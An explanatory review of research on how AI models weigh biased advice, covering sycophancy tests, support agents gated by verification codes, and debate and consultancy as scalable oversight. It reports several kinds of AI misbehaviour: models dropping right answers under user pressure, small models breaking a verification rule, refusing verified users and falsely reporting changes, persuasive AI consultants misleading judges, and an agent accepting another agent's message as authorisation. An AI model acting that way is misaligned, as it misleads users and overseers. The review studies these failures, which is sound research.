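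With an ordinary prompt, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were good at telling when the user was right and when the user was wrong, with a sensitivity d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. The other five models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96 per cent of the time in both cases. Stronger wording made little difference. Textbook citations, which the models could not look up, made five of the seven more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right.

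Basta and colleagues then tried to improve three of the models with a long instruction called evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to treat insistence, claimed status and reports that others agree as reasons to check its answer again, but not to change it. The model should change its answer only for an argument or fact that holds up, and should ask for a reason if the user gives none. A simpler warning told the model to be careful not to just agree with the user. The table shows what happened when the user claimed expertise. A higher threshold c means that the model changes its answer less readily.

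| Model | Instruction | Gives up a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| | Simple warning | 4% | 49% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| | Evidence-gated | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| | Simple warning | 79% | 97% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| | Evidence-gated | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
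| | Simple warning | 65% | 85% | 0.62 | −0.70 |
| | Evidence-gated | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

For GPT-6 Luna, the evidence-gated instruction halved the number of errors that users managed to correct, and d′ hardly changed. The instruction also cut surrendered answers from 7 per cent to 1, so counting only those would have made it look like an improvement. It raised Llama's d′ a lot, but the simple warning raised it just as much. Part of that gain may also be an artefact, because d′ is unreliable for a model that gives way almost every time. The small Ministral model got worse.

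Llama did improve when the user cited a textbook. With the evidence-gated instruction, it still corrected 97 per cent of its wrong answers but gave up only 70 per cent of its right ones, compared with 96 per cent under the ordinary prompt. Its d′ was 1.25, against 0.33 with the simple warning. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so Llama may have recognised the real ones. If so, the instruction helped because the message contained a clue, which the claims of expertise did not.

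The test may slightly understate how well the evidence-gated instruction works. The instruction tells the model to ask for a reason, but the simulated user never answers. A real user who was right could often explain why, and the model might then correct more of its errors.

Models did much better when they could rely on a check that someone else had made. In a second test, models acting as customer-support agents were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had entered a valid code. Five of the seven never made the change without a valid code, in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98 per cent of verified users. Llama was one of the five, even though it had given up almost every answer under pressure.

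The two smaller Ministral models were less dependable. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 36 per cent of the conversations where an unverified user claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified users, and in a fifth of the verified conversations it falsely reported making a change.

### A playbook from past games

Mahmud and colleagues used records from their MixTalk tournament, where buyers can pay to check some of a seller's claims, to try to improve a model's discounting. For each game, they found the buyer that had earned the most against a given seller, and kept the games in which the seller had also done well. They then calculated how often these successful buyers checked each kind of claim and how much they spent on checks. Grok 4.1 Fast had judged claims well but checked too many, so they added these figures to its prompt and capped its spending at 1.25 times the successful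 buyers' average.

Grok's average payoff rose by 0.8 per cent in the 12-fact games and 6.5 per cent in the 24-fact games, while its checking costs fell by 3 and 19 per cent. Its judgement seems to have worsened slightly, although Mahmud and colleagues say that it did not suffer. In the 24-fact games, a 19 per cent saving on costs of 0.27 should have raised the payoff by about 0.05, but it rose by only about 0.03.

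So the playbook led Grok to spend less, but there is no sign that it made Grok better at telling true claims from false ones. Spending less is still useful for an agent that pays for information, and the playbook required no retraining. However, the researchers replayed the senders' original messages, so the senders could not respond to the change. A seller who learned which claims buyers had stopped checking would have good reason to lie about those.

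### Training

Training could in principle teach a skill that a prompt cannot. Pradhan and Goley found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards made models better at telling appropriate methods from inappropriate ones, but did not teach them to check numbers. They suggest training on problems whose premises are sometimes false and must be checked, but did not test this.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models to balance resisting persuasion and accepting it. Basta and colleagues criticize such work for reporting the rates of resistance and acceptance separately, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has become more discerning or has only moved its threshold for accepting persuasion.

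The mix of examples matters, as it did for Song and colleagues' shopping agents, because a model can earn a high reward by learning how common bad advice is. Suppose that 80 per cent of the advice in training is bad, both kinds of mistake are penalised equally, and the model's d′ is 1. The threshold c that earns the most reward is then about 1.4, at which the model accepts 3 per cent of the bad advice and 19 per cent of the good. It makes the right choice 81 per cent of the time during training. If 80 per cent of the advice were good instead, the same model would be right only 34 per cent of the time, while a model that accepted everything would be right 80 per cent of the time.

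To teach a model to be vigilant about motives, a training set would need advisors who earn the same commission but differ in honesty, along with clues to who is honest, such as their past reports or a product's specifications. It would also need advisors who recommend something against their own interest. Otherwise, the model could do well by learning that a commission means bad advice.

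## Can AI receivers check AI advisors?

A receiver that cannot work out how much to discount an advisor's claims can question the advisor or listen to a second advisor who wants the opposite. AI safety researchers have tested both arrangements because they expect people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, and a judge chooses between two answers. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Debate has usually helped human judges. It has helped model judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and much less reliably otherwise.

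### One advisor with an assigned answer

A consultant is an extreme case of a biased advisor. It must defend one of two answers, chosen at random, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a judge hears only "the answer is A", their confidence in A should not change, whether it was 50 or 85 per cent, because the consultant was just as likely to say this if the answer was B.

A judge should change its belief only in response to evidence that a consultant would find harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. Quotations that the judge can verify may meet this standard, but the consultant chose which ones to show. If the consultant could have found equally good quotations for the other answer, the ones it showed should not change the judge's belief.

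A judge can always ignore the consultant and keep its first answer, so judges who become less accurate after a consultancy have trusted the consultant too much. This test is fair only if the judges know how the consultant got its answer, and the studies told them different amounts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same nineteen people as debaters and judges, so the judges knew that a consultant might be lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) instructed judges to trust only quotations that a program had matched to the source text.

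The model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) were told less. Their prompts described a "consultancy game", named the statement that the consultant was defending and asked the judge to probe for flaws, but did not mention that the consultant would be wrong half the time. A model that took the consultant for an ordinary expert had some reason to believe it.

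### What a second advisor adds

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) added a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's game and had the two speak in turn. They proved that consulting both never helps if their biases point the same way and always helps if their biases are opposed. For example, suppose the first advisor wants an action 0.12 above the truth and the second wants one 0.12 below it. The receiver adopts the first advisor's number unless the second proposes one at least 0.24 lower. If the truth is 0.60 and the first advisor reports it, the second would like 0.48, but the closest it can get by objecting is 0.36, which is no better for it than 0.60. If the first advisor instead reports 0.65, the second does better by proposing 0.41, and the first ends up much further from its ideal of 0.72 than if it had told the truth. The receiver therefore learns the exact truth whenever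 it is at least 0.24, while a single advisor with the same bias can convey only "low" or "high". The rule fails below 0.24 because the second advisor has no number low enough to propose. Krishna and Morgan showed that letting the advisors rebut each other can fix such failures.

The debaters in AI experiments have even less incentive to be truthful than these advisors do. Each tries to get the judge to choose its own answer whatever the facts are, so the judge learns nothing from knowing which answer each one supports. Debate can help only through the arguments and evidence the debaters present. A consultant for the wrong answer leaves out the evidence against it, but an opponent has an incentive to present that evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, hypothesizing that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

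### Judges who have not read the story

The early experiments gave the advisors a large and artificial advantage. Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations. The debaters and consultants were people, and judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

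When GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, and judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with stronger advisors. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

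| Judge | Without advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges erred in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates. Model judges were right in 54 per cent of consultancies, but a judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50 per cent when the consultant is right half the time. Each point above 50 means that the judge accepts right consultants two percentage points more often than wrong ones. Model judges were therefore only 8 points more likely to accept a right consultant than a wrong one, compared with 56 points for human judges.

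Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisors were. More persuasive consultants made the model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers, and helped debaters more when they defended right ones.

Model judges did best when the advisors could only quote, and worse when they could only argue. Letting advisors argue freely as well as quote mostly helped whichever side was wrong. The judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, against their instructions.

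In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Also in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates by having them argue against copies of themselves, and model judges became more accurate when judging their debates. They found no such gain from training consultants to persuade.

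### Judges with opinions of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, on which they already had opinions, rather than on a story they knew nothing about. The researchers recruited 68 Americans and others through an online panel, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones, and had GPT-4o argue before them with references to scientific sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

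The overall result for consultancy was flat, but the human judges' beliefs changed a lot. Rahman and colleagues report the judges' answers before and after each session, separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can calculate how often the judges agreed with each kind.

| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed before the session | 62% | 39% |
| Judge agreed after the session | 84% | 63% |

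Support for the consultant rose by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Three rounds of questioning made the judges more willing to accept its advice (their signal-detection threshold c fell from about 0 to −0.7) but hardly better at judging it (their sensitivity d′ rose only from 0.6 to 0.7). The only reason their overall accuracy didn't collapse is that the consultants corrected about as many judges when they were right as they misled when they were wrong.

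Rahman and colleagues then had models judge the debates. Ordinary models were right in 69.8 per cent of debates, the same as people, and models given the background and beliefs of a particular person were right in 78.5 per cent. These figures include whatever the models already knew about COVID-19, so they don't show how much the models learned from the debates.

### People and models judging the same debates

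Carro and colleagues measured what each judge believed beforehand, so they could see what the advice added. They wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. Unlike the advisors in the story experiments, it had no verified quotations.

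Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among 92 people, with 19 switching to the correct statement and 4 switching away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the correct statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than debate produced.

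The gain from debate among the first 92 judges is weak evidence that debate helps, because they started below chance and their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than guessing. But two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Over all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, with 58 people corrected and 25 misled. The effect is modest but fairly solid, which is striking given that the arguments were unverified. A debater defending the true statement about supersonic flight could mention Concorde, which many readers would have remembered.

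Models did not benefit the same way. For the condition in which the researchers gave the judges no beliefs to adopt, the table shows how often each judge chose the true statement before and after the debate.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
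| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Averaged over the first five models, accuracy was 88 per cent both before and after debate. The three small models' accuracy fell by an average of 15 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy fell from nearly three-quarters to no better than chance after it read arguments for both sides.

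Carro and colleagues ran the consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. Over 192 sessions, it changed 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 7 wrong ones. If the consultants caused all of these changes and were wrong in half the sessions, a consultant for the false statement changed a right answer to a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Debate had a similar effect, with 17 right answers lost and 5 wrong ones corrected over 190 sessions. For this judge, a second advisor with the opposite bias gave almost no protection.

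Some of the loss may come from the instructions. In their published prompts, Carro and colleagues tell the judge to use its earlier belief and the arguments, and not to rely on its general knowledge. If the judges in the table were given the same instruction, a model that had learned the answer in training was told to set aside its best evidence. The shopping agent has no such instruction. Still, people often tell models to answer only from the material provided, which would make it easier for whoever wrote the material to mislead the model.

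Most of the model judges also knew the answers already, so a debate could teach them little. To get round this, Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a true or a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a consultancy, Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when it held a true belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when it held a false one, so it seems to have moved towards the consultant in both cases. Debate instead pushed it further towards its assigned belief, and its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4 to 20 per cent when it started with a false belief.

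These assigned beliefs are a weak imitation of real mistaken beliefs. The prompt told the judge to respond authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps the false belief may just be playing its assigned role. People who actually held a false general belief went from 20 to 44 per cent after a debate, but there were only 45 people in this group.

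### When the checker knows less than the advisor

The experiments with stories and the experiments with technologies seem to disagree mostly because their judges lacked different things. Khan and colleagues' model judges had never seen the story, started at chance and gained 28 points from quotations they could trust. Carro and colleagues' model judges already knew most of the answers and received arguments without proof. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, rather than when it has to overturn a belief. They also report that Elasky and colleagues (2026), working on code and logic problems, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

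A large gap doesn't always help, however. The small models were much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 and became less accurate, perhaps because they could not tell good arguments from merely fluent ones. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. People don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably knew the least about the technologies and still benefited.

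The woman's shopping agent could hold its own debate by asking a rival shop's model to argue for the $150 vacuum cleaner. The rival model would usefully point out any specifications that counted against the $400 machine. But the first shop's main advantage is its sales and returns records, which the rival cannot quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater for the wrong answer can invent a story in which that answer is right. The vigilance harness would not solve this problem either.

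### Errors that advisor and checker share

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the advisor. Suppose an honest advisor and its checker are each wrong about one product in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one product in a hundred. If their mistakes come from the same false claims in the same training text, the checker will approve all of the advisor's errors. Two copies of one model, or two models from one developer, will probably fall somewhere in between.

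A seller can also exploit the similarity between models deliberately, by testing its arguments on a copy of the customer's model. Khan and colleagues used a similar method to produce persuasive consultants. GPT-4-Turbo, without having read the story, chose the best of sixteen arguments, and it then served as the main judge. In this setting, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. An advisor doesn't strictly need the same model, because arguments that one model chose also tended to persuade others.

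There is little direct evidence of a family effect. Of the five large models, Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most when Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater, as one would expect if related models share blind spots. But this is only one judge, and Carro and colleagues suggest instead that Sonnet 4 is too close to Opus 4.5 in ability. Khan and colleagues tested whether judges favoured debaters built on their own model and found no clear sign that they did. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the same debates to judges of equal ability from different developers, with each developer's model taking a turn as debater.

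Adding more checkers helps less when they share errors. Sonnet 4 was right 79 per cent of the time after the debates. If three judges are each that accurate and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right 89 per cent of the time. With seven judges it is right 96 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 79 per cent of the time, however many judges there are.

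Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges, each a copy of Sonnet 4, and gave most of the judges on a panel either a true or a false belief. The majority vote of three judges was right 95 per cent of the time when two of them started with the true belief and 12 per cent when two started with the false one. So the vote mostly reproduced the belief the researchers had planted. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

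Letting the copies discuss the question did not help. In panels of three, the judge in the minority switched three times as often as those in the majority, and slightly more often when the minority answer was right than when it was wrong. When the researchers required the panel to agree, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent during discussion, while panels of seven copies fell from 51 to 48. The mixed panels also had different personas, so Carro and colleagues cannot say which kind of variety made the difference. They also planted the errors themselves, so the results don't measure how often copies of a model are wrong together in ordinary use.

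### What checking costs

Questioning an advisor takes time, and some receivers in the MixTalk tournament checked more than the gain in accuracy justified. Michael and colleagues accounted for this by deducting 0.05 from a judge's score for every extra round. The rest of the score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer. Without extra rounds, a judge who said 50 per cent scored −1, and one who was 95 per cent sure scored −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong.

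| | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 4.2 | −1.16 |

By this measure, only in the debates between people did the average judge score better than by tossing a coin at the start. In the other three settings, the penalty for extra rounds lowered scores by about 0.2 points. Without it, these judges would still only have roughly matched the coin, despite being right at least three-quarters of the time, because the points they lost on confident mistakes cancelled out what they gained from learning more. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, and a buyer with $400 at stake might accept more rounds.

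Longer transcripts do not reliably help model judges. In Khan and colleagues' debates, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became noticeably less accurate with more rounds. In consultancy, accuracy did improve with more rounds.

A receiver could save money by checking advice only when it is unsure, if its confidence were a good guide to whether it is right. People's confidence is a fairly good guide. When Khan and colleagues set aside the debates in which human judges were less than 75 per cent confident, they kept 65 per cent of the questions, and the judges answered 94 per cent of those correctly. Model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict because the two answers had swapped places, yet was more than 98 per cent confident both times. In Carro and colleagues' panels, judges with a false belief were less confident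 when they were right than when they were wrong, so a receiver like that would be more likely to skip a check when it was wrong.

Agents sometimes skip checks that take little effort. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, an agent treated another agent's message as authorisation. An operator can make such a check compulsory, as with the valid code required in Basta and colleagues' customer-support test. A shopping agent's operator could require an independent test result before any purchase above a set price. This works for facts that someone other than the seller has recorded, but those seldom include whether a machine will suit a particular buyer's flat.
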